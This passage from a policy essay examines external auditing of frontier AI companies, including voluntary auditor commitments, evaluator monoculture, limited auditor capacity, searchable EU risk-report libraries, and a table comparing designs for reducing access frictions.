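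At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The White House said the auditors will "monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. The companies are also supposed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and each aims to have a board committee review its compliance.

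These promises are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The dated commitments also don't cover what the auditors can see or whether the public will get a report. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 for a less thorough review than the first assurance level requires. Because the companies hire the auditors, this arrangement is closer to the credit-rating model than to a pooled fund.

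### Can a few auditors replace wide access?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, presents outside assessments in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) as a way to confirm or supplement companies' own work "where appropriate". Auditors with deep access can find problems that ordinary customers can't. For example, a company's public chatbot may be well protected while its staff use a more dangerous version with fewer controls, which customers couldn't discover however much API access they bought.

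But auditors can miss flaws that outsiders would find. Suppose three auditors each have a 60 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 94 percent (1 − 0.4^3), but if they use the same methods and miss the same things, it could stay near 60 percent. With fifty independent outsiders who each have only a 3 percent chance, the chance that at least one finds it is 78 percent (1 − 0.97^50). Adding these outsiders to auditors who all make the same mistakes would raise the chance from about 60 percent to 91 percent.

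The similarity between auditors is a concern. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that warns of a "monoculture" because many evaluators share professional and social circles with AI companies' staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, adds that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members depend on the same network of charitable funders. As a partial remedy, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on each company to embed several organizations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree.

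There are also too few auditors to examine everything. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on this kind of safety evaluation. Mandatory audits of catastrophic risks could occupy most of them, leaving few to study more common problems. For example, an audit of a model's ability to help build weapons would reveal nothing about bias when a company uses that model to screen job applicants.

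Some tests work better from an ordinary account. For example, a tester might check whether a company's defenses against abuse notice a criminal who splits a harmful task across several accounts. If the company knows the accounts belong to a tester and gives them special treatment, the test won't show how the defenses work in practice. Brundage and colleagues therefore say legal protection may matter more than special access for such tests.

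Ordinary users can also help detect when an audit is out of date. A tool called stampr-AI compares a model's answers over time to check whether the company has changed the model behind its API. Auditors can't replace this scrutiny from users, but they could do much of the work that requires confidential files, leaving outsiders free to study how people use the products.

### Do searchable reports make disclosure more useful?

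Published audits can run to hundreds of pages, so they still take effort to use. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish yearly assessments of the risks they create, along with outside audits. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe a free library that their publication, Tech Policy Press, built from these documents. When a user connects it to an AI assistant and asks a question, the assistant retrieves passages with links to the original pages.

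Platforms pay for these audits themselves, but the auditor can still reach a conclusion the platform doesn't want. For the second year in a row, the consulting firm FTI rated Pornhub as failing to comply with its duty to protect minors. But Pornhub again refused to check the age of everyone who visits its site, which shows that an audit may change little unless a regulator acts on it.

The library has several limits. Its software extracts text from the documents and can make errors, especially in tables, footnotes and scans. The search matches exact words, so a search for "deepfake" could miss the passage in X's report that refers to "synthetic intimate imagery". A user who finds nothing should try other terms before concluding that a company ignored the subject. Some of the 2026 reports weren't out yet when the article appeared on December 1.

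Better search can't add information that a company left out. TikTok reported labeling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir couldn't tell whether that was all the AI-generated content on the platform. They also note that the reports don't show whether companies keep their users safe. The library saves readers time, but they still need a platform's data to check its claims.

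### Which design suits which kind of friction?

| Friction | Design | Who bears the cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of testing | Pooled fund that assigns and pays auditors | AI companies | Moderate: a field experiment with pollution audits, but none with AI |
| Price of testing | Public computing and grants | Taxpayers or donors | Weak: they clearly cut costs, but nobody has measured the added scrutiny |
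| Price of records | Fee waivers | Taxpayers, and other requesters if the queue grows | Weak for AI records; federal fees bring in little |
| Delay | Approval by default for low-risk requests | The public, if officials miss a harmful request | Weak: a precedent in drug trials |
| Delay | Published waiting times | The decision-maker, at little cost | Weak: the US backlog grew despite them |
| Effort of getting access | Standard agreements, application support and secure remote access | Companies and support organizations | Weak: some adoption and small trials |
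| Effort of finding information | Algorithm registers and searchable libraries | Agencies and publishers | Moderate: both exist, but with known gaps |
| Effort of many separate requests | Mandatory verification | AI companies | Weak for AI: Illinois audits start in 2028 |
| Legal risk | Safe harbors | AI companies, which give up some claims | Indirect: surveys and experience in software security |
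| Conditions on publication | AEF-1's terms on reporting and redaction | AI companies, which lose some control | Weak: evaluators have adopted them, but their effect is unknown |
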